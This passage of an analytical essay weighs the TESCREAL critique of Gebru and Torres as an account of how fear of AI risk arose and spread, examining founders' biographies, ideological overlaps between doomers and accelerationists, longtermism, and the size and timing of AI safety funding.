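The paper's main conclusion concerns why people want to build AGI, not why so many others came to regard it as a danger. *TESCREAL*, Torres's encyclopedia entry for Oxford University Press, keeps to this narrower subject and presents the framework as a way of understanding the root causes of the AGI race.

To explain why AI risk came to be recognized, a critic has to add three claims. The first is that belief in a technological utopia made at least some believers afraid of AI. The second is that those people brought the fear into universities, companies and newspapers. The third is that outsiders accepted it because of the believers' influence, and not mainly because of the arguments or progress in AI.

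Torres takes most of this further step in the Truthdig essay, published ten months before the paper. Torres writes there that the ideologies "also explain the recent emergence of 'AI doomerism'". Torres describes people who first saw AGI as the way to paradise and then, "as the AGI finish line got closer", began to worry that it might destroy humanity instead. Longtermism greatly increased this worry, since Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10^58 digital people. Torres says that longtermists pioneered the field of AI safety to make sure those people would exist.

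The dates don't quite fit this story. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about AI by 2003, when powerful AI was not in sight and the most advanced systems could barely recognise a face. In the later conversation, Torres also placed the change in the early 2000s. So at least in Yudkowsky, who did the most to spread the fear, it arose well before the progress that supposedly caused it. This helps Torres's wider case, since a fear that arose so early can't have been a response to powerful AI systems. But it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky became afraid while Kurzweil and Goertzel, who shared most of his hopes, stayed far more cheerful.

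A year later, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), Torres made the claim about origins more directly, writing that the "doomer narrative largely emerged out of the Rationalist and EA movements". Torres mainly accuses the same movements of starting the AGI race, which Torres thinks would probably not exist today without the doomers. Torres also asks why people who expect a catastrophe keep founding and funding the companies that might cause it. Torres's partial answer is that they think someone will build AGI anyway and would rather do it themselves.

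Gebru has said more than Torres about how the fear spread to people outside the bundle. In the 2023 conversation, she said Bengio was "not in that bundle", but he had talked to Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". She said Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, hadn't belonged to the bundle either, and pointed out that his former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. On her account, deep learning researchers and the bundle merged inside companies like DeepMind and OpenAI.

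This is the weakest part of the account. A conversation with Tegmark may have changed Bengio's mind, but Tegmark could have done so by giving him good arguments, and Gebru doesn't explain why that isn't what happened. Torres also recalled that when they were active in the movement years earlier, its members struggled to convince people such as Hinton and Bengio that superintelligence mattered. If the movement had been trying for years without success, its efforts can hardly be the whole reason both men were worried by 2023.

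Torres thinks AGI is dangerous. In 2026 they told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to build it would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Torres counts replacement by posthumans as extinction, while many transhumanists would count it as success. Torres, the best-known critic of the AI doomers, therefore agrees with them that nobody should build AGI now. Torres explains the doomers' fear by its origins but doesn't conclude that it is unfounded.

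### Who met the idea through the movements

Torres's best evidence concerns the founders of DeepMind, the first of today's big AGI companies. In 2001 Yudkowsky set up SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism and the Singularity, including "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Shane Legg contributed to it. In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and in 2010 both Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there. Hassabis then followed Thiel to Thiel's mansion and asked him for money to start a company. According to Salon, Thiel offered $1.85 million, "and that's how DeepMind was born". The following year Legg wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

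All this happened before deep learning had its first major successes and before any AI company had a powerful product to sell. This evidence passes the test of timing, and it shows that at least one founder feared AGI while he was setting out to build it. It is less clear which way the influence ran. Someone who already wanted to build a thinking machine in 2001 had few places to talk about it, and might have joined Yudkowsky's list for that reason.

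In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Torres admits that Altman was partly trolling Yudkowsky, who had been complaining about the race. But Altman had already called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI.

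Anthropic's ties are the closest. Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Tallinn that AGI could be an existential risk, and Tallinn later led an early funding round for the company. Many of the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had links to effective altruism. Religion News Service also notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Torres told the same reporter that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company".

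Other critics give ideology a smaller role. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, interest in AGI revived in the 2010s because companies like OpenAI took up the term, which later became central to their marketing. Torres had already argued that Microsoft and Google obviously want profits but that "the profit motive is only part of the picture". The early history supports Torres on this point, since DeepMind's founders made AGI their explicit goal in 2010, when it would have put off most investors. Marketing better explains why so many companies talk about AGI now.

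Together, these biographies are good evidence that people from the TESCREAL bundle helped start the AGI race and that several of them sincerely feared it. They are much weaker evidence about how AI risk gained recognition, because they cover perhaps a dozen founders and investors. Recognition depended on university researchers, editors and officials, most of whom had never posted on the SL4 mailing list.

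### How other scholars use the account

The framework has spread well beyond the people who proposed it. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, covers the TESCREAL ideologies in his book *Tech Agnostic* and considers them more influential than most of the world's religions. Some philosophers of AI are unimpressed. Seth Lazar, for example, told Religion News Service that the framework ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

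The most ambitious recent use of the TESCREAL account is a November 2026 study by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, who argue that AI safety research leaves out harm to Black people. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself. They take from Gebru and Torres a genealogy that runs from first-wave eugenics to the AI safety movement, and conclude that the neglect of anti-Blackness is "not an accident" but a consequence of the movement's roots. They thus use a paper about why people want AGI to explain what safety researchers study.

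To test the argument, Silva collected the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and used language models to classify them. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, slightly above the share on ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

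The finding that safety researchers rarely write about race seems solid, though it follows partly from the study's definitions. The study counts work on social bias in language models as ethics unless its authors treat it mainly as a problem of frontier safety, so the safety category was bound to contain little about race. Silva admits this, and therefore also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its category. The models were given only titles and abstracts, but a second model's labels matched the original ones almost perfectly on which papers named Black communities, and the few errors found in a human check were papers the study had missed.

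The claim that eugenic roots explain why these researchers ignore race is much weaker. More than a third of the safety papers were about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, and 37% of all safety papers described no harm. Only 28 dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Eugenic roots don't explain why most of these researchers also ignore the catastrophes they are said to be obsessed with. A simpler possibility is that technical papers seldom discuss people at all. Counting how often other machine learning papers mention race would help test this, but the study coded race only in papers on ethics and safety.

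## Do the seven movements form one ideology that would produce fear of AI?

Gebru and Torres treat seven movements as a single cause. This can explain the rise of AI risk only if the movements' members share a set of beliefs and those beliefs make people afraid of AI. Critics of the TESCREAL label doubt both claims.

### Shared premises and individual believers

Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk, thinks the label has a real use. People in Silicon Valley argue so much about AI that an outsider can miss how much they agree on. They tend to assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very soon, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers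 and one law for everyone. "Liberal democracy" would be a good name for those shared beliefs.

But people can take part in a debate without accepting all its usual premises. Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who believes one of the seven ideas as believing them all, when effective altruists quite often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Members of these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train" when they follow a series of strange arguments for a while and then refuse to go further, and they stop at different points. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets. Brennan adds that many people who work in tech, including on AI, have never heard of any of the seven.

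James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left. In their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they accuse the label's supporters of imagining a toxic bundle of ideas promoted by a cabal of rich technologists. They share some of the critics' hostility to those technologists. But they say that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing, which the critics ignore, and that condemning them all makes it harder to think about new technology when people badly need to. They were still making this case in November 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

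The connections Gebru and Torres cite are mostly public, so "conspiracy" is an unfair word for what they describe. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres adds several to those in the original paper. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil were both active Extropians, and an Extropian coined the word "singularitarian". Yudkowsky hired Goertzel to work at the Singularity Institute, and Goertzel took the term AGI from Shane Legg, who had once worked for him. Torres also lists ten texts, from Max More's "The Extropian Principles" to Bostrom's early papers, and says that anyone who reads them will recognise what people say at Silicon Valley parties today.

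These overlaps exist among the movements' founders. Yudkowsky and Bostrom fit almost every movement in the acronym, but Brennan's complaint is about the thousands of people who came later.

Torres has answered the point about left-wing futurists. R.U. Sirius, who once edited a transhumanist magazine, recalled warning its publishers around 2007 that he was a leftist with a libertarian streak. One of them said he was too, and another wasn't even sure about the libertarian streak. In their conversation, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Torres and Sirius, 2023), Torres accepted that transhumanists vary a good deal, but replied that Hughes's influence is minor compared with Bostrom's. Torres added that the label is meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements, and that those aspects have become the most influential. Defining the label this way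 is reasonable for describing who has power in Silicon Valley, but bad for finding out what most members of the movements believe.

In the later essay, Torres counts someone as a TESCREAList only if they believe we ought to create a posthuman species, either by transforming ourselves or by building our successors. Torres notes that Gebru may not agree. This requirement addresses much of Brennan's objection, because someone who joined effective altruism to buy malaria nets no longer counts. But it also excludes effective altruists who fear AI and have no interest in posthumans, and Torres needs to include them for the ideology to explain how the fear spread.

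Torres believes that few people in Silicon Valley would be excluded, since "nearly everyone" there is a transhumanist. Torres says many don't use the word because they take the belief for granted, as people do the belief that the Earth is round. When Sirius doubted that the owners and programmers would accept the whole bundle, Torres agreed that many would reject the labels but suspected they would accept the ideas, such as merging AI with our brains. A survey could test this, but Torres doesn't cite one. Torres points out that other writers have described much the same outlook under other names. The astrophysicist Adam Becker calls it the "ideology of technological salvation", and Douglas Rushkoff, who has talked to tech billionaires about their plans, calls it "The Mindset". Their agreement is decent evidence about billionaires, but much weaker evidence about engineers and hardly any about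 the university researchers who took up AI risk.

### What descent from eugenics shows

Julian Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society is not evidence of what an engineer who joined an AI company in 2015, and who may never have heard of him, believes. A critic needs evidence about living people to show that eugenic attitudes survive. The most serious evidence concerns Bostrom, who matters here because his book did so much to make AI risk respectable.

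Torres (2023), in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, describes finding an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics. In it he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised after Torres found it. Truthdig published Torres's complaint that Bostrom had apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim, although Bostrom did say that he repudiated the email. In 2002 he warned about "dysgenic pressures" and suggested that humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which is harder to attribute to youth. First-wave eugenicists had the same worry, so the link to eugenics is more than historical.

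*Superintelligence* also discusses genetic selection, but it is weaker evidence because Bostrom is mostly forecasting there, not recommending. The subject comes up in a chapter on ways a superintelligence might arise, alongside AI, brain emulation, brain–computer interfaces and networks of people. Bostrom gives selective breeding one paragraph. He thinks it would be too slow and would face "major political and moral hurdles", and he expects biotechnology to achieve the same result sooner.

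The word "eugenics" also covers a wide range of views in this debate. Torres told Sirius that altering inherited genes to prevent terrible diseases could sometimes be permissible, but worried mainly that it would lead to enhancement. Someone with a similar view could still count as a second-wave eugenicist by another person's definition.

Even if eugenic attitudes were common in the movements, they wouldn't explain the fear of AI. Someone who ranks people by intelligence may well fear a machine smarter than everyone, but might just as easily welcome it, as many transhumanists have. A fixation on intelligence can explain why people find superintelligence important, but not whether they want it.

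### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

A proposed cause passes the direction test if it would produce fear of AI and not enthusiasm for it. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop advanced AI research. Marc Andreessen is an accelerationist, someone who wants AI built as fast as possible and regards warnings of catastrophe as harmful. In his manifesto, he wrote that slowing AI down will cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Torres counts both men as TESCREALists. If they share an ideology, it can't explain why Yudkowsky fears AI and Andreessen doesn't.

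In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres calls the quarrel between accelerationists and effective altruists a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres writes, the two groups would be about an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from AI ethics. Both want our descendants to spread through space, use far more energy and keep consciousness going. They disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Guillaume Verdon, who founded "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, has put the probability at "zero or near zero". They also disagree about regulation, since most accelerationists are libertarians.

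Comments by two people in the AI debate are good evidence for Torres's claim that the movements resemble each other. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, made much the same joke when someone asked on Twitter what to call a person who was e/acc about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. He replied that the usual term was "doomer".

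This describes the two camps persuasively, but it gives up most of the explanation for the fear of AI. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen want the same future and differ over the chance that AI will destroy it, then Yudkowsky's fear comes from his estimate of that chance, which he can't have got from a vision that Andreessen shares. To explain that estimate, a critic would have to look at the arguments about AI that Yudkowsky accepts and Andreessen rejects, or at some other difference between them, such as Andreessen's investments.

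Yudkowsky's own history is an even better test because it compares the same person before and after he changed his mind about AI in the early 2000s. He was a transhumanist who expected a singularity in both periods. His hopes for the future stayed much the same, so they can't explain why his view of AI changed completely.

Torres could reply that people who share this vision of a vast and happy future have more to lose. That probably helps explain why some of them have devoted their careers to AI risk. But the same reasoning should frighten Verdon. On Bostrom's figure of 10^58 future people, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10^49 lives. Verdon says he aims to increase energy use rather than the number of happy lives, but he too has called the loss of all consciousness the worst possible outcome.

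Verdon isn't frightened of AI, because he thinks delay is the greater danger. He has written that "deceleration is the real killer". Longtermists can argue this way too. Torres points out that MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, treats technological stagnation as a grave threat and suggests that AGI could replace human researchers if the population falls. So someone who cares about the far future above all else could decide either that AI must be delayed or that it should be built as soon as possible.

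The two camps didn't develop independently, which slightly weakens the comparison. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, AI safety is one of e/acc's chief adversaries, and the name "e/acc" is a jab at effective altruism. Accelerationists like Verdon are therefore partly reacting against people who fear AI. That doesn't apply to Kurzweil, whose cheerful book on the singularity came out in 2005, when hardly anyone was publicly afraid of AI.

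Silva suggests a different connection between the ideology and the fear, in which the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". This fits the founders of several AI companies, who said they were worried about AI and started building it anyway. But this account makes the fear a cause of the AGI race and doesn't explain where the fear came from.

The ideology explains who paid attention to AI risk better than it explains why they were afraid. In 2003 most AI researchers had no reason to think about superintelligence, while transhumanists had been looking forward to it for years. Someone who already takes an idea seriously is more likely to notice a problem with it. That would explain why the early worriers came from the same mailing lists as the early enthusiasts, even if transhumanism doesn't make people afraid.

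### What executives write

Torres says that the heads of the major AI companies share the Silicon Valley worldview. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure a simpler belief in their published writing, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. An executive who thinks AI tutors will fix unequal schools, for example, could hold this "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" without any opinion about posthumans or distant galaxies.

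Pérez-Urbina first listed 19 people, including the chief executives and technology chiefs of the leading generative AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The study covers 14 texts dating from 2017 to 2025, two by each of seven people on the list. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences as for or against the doctrine, counted the labels per thousand words, and gave double weight to the ones that seemed most central.

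Each text then got two scores. The first, adherence, is the total for the doctrine minus the total against it. The second, balance, is the smaller total divided by the sum of both. A text with 10 points for and 5 against would have an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third, meaning it favours the doctrine but includes some opposing points. A balance of zero means the text is completely one-sided.

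The typical text was moderately favourable to the doctrine, but the scores varied widely. Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided in its favour. Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly unfavourable, while his later essay about the benefits of AI combined utopian hopes with serious reservations. Pérez-Urbina concludes that the executives are not a single bloc. Torres could fairly answer that people who share an ideology can be expected to differ in how confident they are.

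The scores are also weak evidence about fear. An author who proposes a technical remedy for a danger earns points for the doctrine, so someone terrified of superintelligence who wanted to spend billions on technical safety research would look like a believer. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admits a risk and then manages, justifies or resolves it in a way that favours technology. Pérez-Urbina considers this pattern insidious, and it may be, but an engineer who sincerely feared an accident would also propose a technical remedy.

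Pérez-Urbina reports that the executives became more polarised after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, because the most extreme texts in both directions date from after the launch. But ten of the 14 texts date from after the launch, so most of the extremes would probably fall there by chance. Only two of the seven authors, Sundar Pichai and Vinod Khosla, have one text from before the launch and one from after, and both became much more favourable to the doctrine.

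Sam Altman's score rose from moderately favourable in his July 2024 text to extremely favourable in his September 2024 text. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience and the occasion, not a change of conviction. If so, executives' essays are poor evidence of any deeply held ideology, including the one Torres describes.

Pérez-Urbina also notes that 18 of the 19 didn't sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the talk of safety at the time. A missing signature is weak evidence of that, because an executive can believe in the danger and still refuse to stop work. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all on the list, and all three signed the statement about extinction from AI that same year.

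### Does the fear depend on longtermism?

Torres calls longtermism a major reason for the doomers' alarm, because longtermists count the trillions of people who would never be born as a greater loss than the deaths of the 8 billion alive today. Brennan thinks the disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might drive us extinct in 30 years worry about AI, while people who don't think so worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

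Arithmetic supports Brennan. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone now alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. At 1% it is 80 million, which is enough to worry someone who doesn't care about the far future. Longtermism starts to matter when the odds are tiny. At one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among the living is eight, so the case for making the risk a global priority would have to rest on the trillions of people who might be born later.

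Torres can cite philosophers, including Bostrom, who have defended such reasoning. But Brennan says that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. The people who worry about AI generally expect it to become extraordinarily powerful well before 2100. Philosophers in these movements often treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes and look for ways to avoid the conclusion.

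Longtermism makes its followers care about extinction, but they need a separate estimate of the danger from AI to rank it first. Brennan's example of climate change shows this. The longtermist Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that a longtermist who looked at this number alone should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for such a ban, because they believe that other dangers, including AI, are larger.

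Many effective altruists don't rank AI risk first. Torres says the movement includes people who mainly care about global poverty or farm animals and aren't much interested in AGI. Torres gave up longtermism but still thinks AGI is dangerous, and Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. So people can apparently belong to one of the seven movements without fearing AI, or still fear it after they leave.

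A good reply is that longtermism may have mattered more at the beginning. Twenty years ago few people expected AI to kill anyone then alive, so people who cared only about the living had little reason to study it, while someone who cared about the next million years might have thought it worth starting early. This fits Bostrom, who was writing about the value of a vast future in 2003.

This account fits Yudkowsky less well. Torres told Sirius that transhumanists were at first concerned with their own fate and turned to the far future during the 2000s. Yudkowsky has said that he grew up believing he would live forever. When he became worried about AI, his own life was at stake as well as everyone else's.

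## How much money was there, and did it come before recognition?

An idea that began among a few transhumanists could still have spread because rich people paid to spread it. Critics who say this usually start with a funding total. The best-known totals come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication scholar who tracks the groups that warn of an AI catastrophe and their donors. She put the funding at about $500 million in December 2023, later at more than $1 billion, and at $2.879 billion in October 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited her research in arguing that public distrust of AI was not organic.

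### What the billions include

The jump from $500 million to over $1 billion came mostly from counting the Future of Life Institute. In an X post preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that the data behind two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the institute's $665 million. With that money included, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

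Most of the $665 million was a gift of cryptocurrency made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum network. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of grant records updated in January 2025, puts the institute's AI safety grants for 2024 at only about $5 million. The institute also pays for its own campaigns, but unspent money can't have influenced anyone's views.

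Weiss-Blatt's total for October 2026 has five parts:

| Funder | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $2.034 billion | 70.7% |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million | 16.9% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly Jaan Tallinn's money | $216 million | 7.5% |
| Macroscopic, a smaller grant-maker | $112.4 million | 3.9% |
| Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt | $30 million | 1.0% |

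Coefficient Giving gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table's figure for its AI safety grants, $2.034 billion, is hard to reconcile with other counts. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports that the foundation had given about $2.8 billion to all causes by the end of 2024, of which about $336 million, or 12%, went to AI safety. To reach the table's figure, it would have had to give AI safety another $1.7 billion in less than two years, after giving about $64 million in 2024. Its grants have grown, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports one of $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research. But Weiss-Blatt's figure probably also includes grants that others would classify differently, such as those for building the effective altruism movement.

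Adding up different funds' totals can also count the same dollar twice. The Future of Life Institute has contributed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, and about 40% of the money that the smaller Long-Term Future Fund received in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. A total for a "network" can also double-count money, because a transfer between two members can look like spending.

A narrower count gives a much smaller total. For 2024, the survey of grant records puts grants from all funders at $111.2 million, and separately estimates that AI companies spend about $32 million a year on their own safety teams. More than half of the grant money came from Open Philanthropy. This concentration supports the critics' case better than the size of the totals does, because people in a field with one dominant funder have reason to care what that funder thinks.

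### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

A far larger figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report on effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. By the group's own account, donors had "deployed" only $5.9 billion of the total. The other $37.8 billion, about 86%, was publicly pledged but not yet spent, and consisted largely of a promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their shares.

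The $5.9 billion also covers many causes besides AI. It appears to include all $3.9 billion that the group attributes to Coefficient Giving. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Coefficient Giving's grants support global health, animal rights and the effective altruism community as well as AI safety. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to health and poverty charities, to $1 billion. If AI safety received 12% of the $3.9 billion, its share up to 2024, it got about $470 million. The Bull Moose Project also lists LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the main funders, even though he has written a book about how much good AI could do.

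The group describes its own figures inconsistently. Its summary puts political giving at a little over $611 million, but its president, Buzzetti, writes in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence* that the network has spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That would count every grant for malaria or chicken welfare as support for Democrats or left-wing causes.

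Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the report's publisher, the Bull Moose Project, shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. Pixel Envy sees the report as part of a lobbying fight between AI companies. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in a year, more than all grant-makers gave to AI safety in 2024. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group. These connections don't make Bull Moose's arithmetic wrong, but under the symmetry test, anyone who distrusts calls for regulation because of Anthropic's $20 million should be at least as suspicious of the $125 million on the other side.

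### Funding from 2000 to 2017

Only money given by 2017 can explain how AI risk gained recognition between 2000 and 2017, and it was a tiny fraction of these totals. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that the field began with modest gifts from a few private donors, and that Musk and others brought much more money in 2015. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, estimated the field's yearly spending from 2014 onward by adding up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked on the risk from superintelligence. The Thiel entries in the table below come from Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* and from a fundraising appeal by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute.

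| Year | Money for work on AI risk | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Brian and Sabine Atkins fund the Singularity Institute, which then aims to speed up AI | None |
| 2006–07 | Peter Thiel offers $300,000 in matching funds | First Singularity Summit |
| 2009 | Small private donations | AAAI panel meets and is sceptical |
| 2012 | Cambridge centre has no long-term funding yet | Founders announce the centre |
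| 2013 | Thiel offers up to $250,000 in matching funds | |
| 2014 | Field spends $1.75 million | *Superintelligence* becomes a bestseller |
| 2015 | Field spends $3.3 million; Musk gives $10 million, mostly for later years | Puerto Rico meeting and open letter |
| 2016 | Field spends $6.6 million; Open Philanthropy starts its AI programme | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2017 | Forecast of $9 million to $10.5 million | Asilomar principles |

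The Future of Life Institute funded Farquhar's research, and a movement that wants donations may have an incentive to understate its funding. Farquhar warns that the figures for companies are very rough, and leaves out mainstream computer science that might prove useful for safety. Still, the estimates would have to be many times too low for the true totals to approach the sums that critics quote.

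The earliest gift on the list paid for faster AI, as doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* notes, which is the opposite of what critics suppose. Yudkowsky came to fear AI while his known backers were still paying to speed it up. Thiel's money can't be the reason, because he offered $100,000 in February 2006, about three years after Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Live Forever Club also says Thiel considers the singularity desirable, so it would be odd for him to fund fear of it.

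The large sums also came too late to explain *Superintelligence* or the meeting in Puerto Rico. Musk announced his $10 million about ten days after the meeting ended, and Farquhar assumes that researchers spent none of it before 2016. Some signatories of the open letter may have hoped for grants, since Musk and Tallinn had both attended the meeting. That hope could well have helped persuade younger academics to sign, but it is a poor explanation for someone like Eric Horvitz, who already ran a research laboratory at Microsoft.

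Open Philanthropy turned to AI later still. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had argued publicly in 2012 against funding the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy joined Musk in paying for the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015 and began its own AI programme in 2016. By then the book was a bestseller and eminent researchers had signed the letter, so money from the movement's largest funder seems to have followed recognition, at least at first. Donors who had got rich from cryptocurrency came after that, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates a wave of their gifts to MIRI to 2017.

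The timing fits the argument about money much better for what happened after AI risk gained recognition. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants for the field at $330 million by 2023, and think it "difficult to overstate" how much they mattered. The grants paid for conferences, fellowships, academic research and new organisations. One grantee, the Center for AI Safety, organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The statement might have existed without Open Philanthropy, but critics who say that donors helped turn a recognised subject into a large, well-organised field are almost certainly right. Campos, who founded a nonprofit that works on AI risk, makes much the same point.

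### What small gifts could do

The argument from money is stronger when it focuses on the small sums given before 2015. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists lifetime totals of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and $1.63 million for Tallinn. Each is about a tenth of the $15.9 million that Open Philanthropy eventually gave, and less than the whole field spent in 2014. But in a field of a dozen people, a donor who pays three or four salaries has a great deal of influence over whether the field survives.

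In 2014, nearly all the work on AI risk took place at two institutes, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Campos and Schiff say that *Superintelligence* drew largely on ideas from members of both. If the institutes' donors had stopped giving in 2008, Bostrom might have had less material for the book, or written about something else.

The timing supports this version, and critics would benefit from using it more. It shows that a few donors kept a small group of believers working long enough to develop and publish their arguments. It doesn't explain why people outside the group accepted those arguments, because the donors were paying hardly anyone outside it. Thiel is also an awkward example for an account that links money to fear of AI, since the $1.85 million he offered DeepMind was more than he ever gave MIRI.

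### Work that nobody else would fund

Donors can answer that they paid for work nobody else would fund. Campos and Schiff write that the field began without university programmes, specialised courses or credentials, so funders had to choose people and teams without the usual signs of ability.

Government budgets support the claim that AI safety was neglected. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* reports that the US National Science Foundation spent about $195 million in 2015 on information and intelligent systems, the category that includes much of its AI research. That is about 60 times what the whole AI safety field spent that year. The foundation later announced a $20 million programme on safe AI for 2023 and 2024, with $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models.

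A critic can reply that nobody else funded the work because the specialists saw nothing there to study, which was roughly the AAAI panel's view in 2009. Other funders' lack of interest shows that a subject is neglected, but it doesn't show that the subject deserves money. The donors' defence works better against the charge that they bought researchers' opinions, because in 2014 almost the entire budget went to people who already believed in the danger, leaving hardly any to influence anyone else.

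Provisional figures from AI Impacts put equity deals with AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, more than 700 times the spending Farquhar found on AI safety. Some donors funded both. In 2015, the year of his $10 million gift, Musk joined Thiel, Sam Altman and others in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI, though they never paid the full amount.

Philanthropists who wanted to build AI also outspent those who feared it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) lists nine wealthy donors who gave a total of $583.5 million after 2015 to nonprofits that develop AI or study its effects. One of them, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, gave $125 million to his own AI institute in February 2018, more than five times what the AI safety field had spent over the previous four years combined. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute,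 publicly dismissed the danger from superintelligence. Anyone who discounts Bostrom's warnings because of a donor's money would have to discount Etzioni's view for the same reason.

The gap between the two budgets shows that AI risk had little money behind it, but it doesn't show that the money had little effect. Persuading people costs far less than building machines. With $10 million, a company could buy only a modest amount of computing power, while a donor could support dozens of academics and several conferences.

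### Anthropic's share sale

The sums may soon be much larger. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, wrote in September that Anthropic's share sale would bring the effective altruism movement "billions and billions of dollars". Torres objects partly to how effective altruists have handled money before. MacAskill persuaded Sam Bankman-Fried to get rich in order to give money away, and Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. The movement's umbrella organisation also bought what Torres calls a castle in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million.

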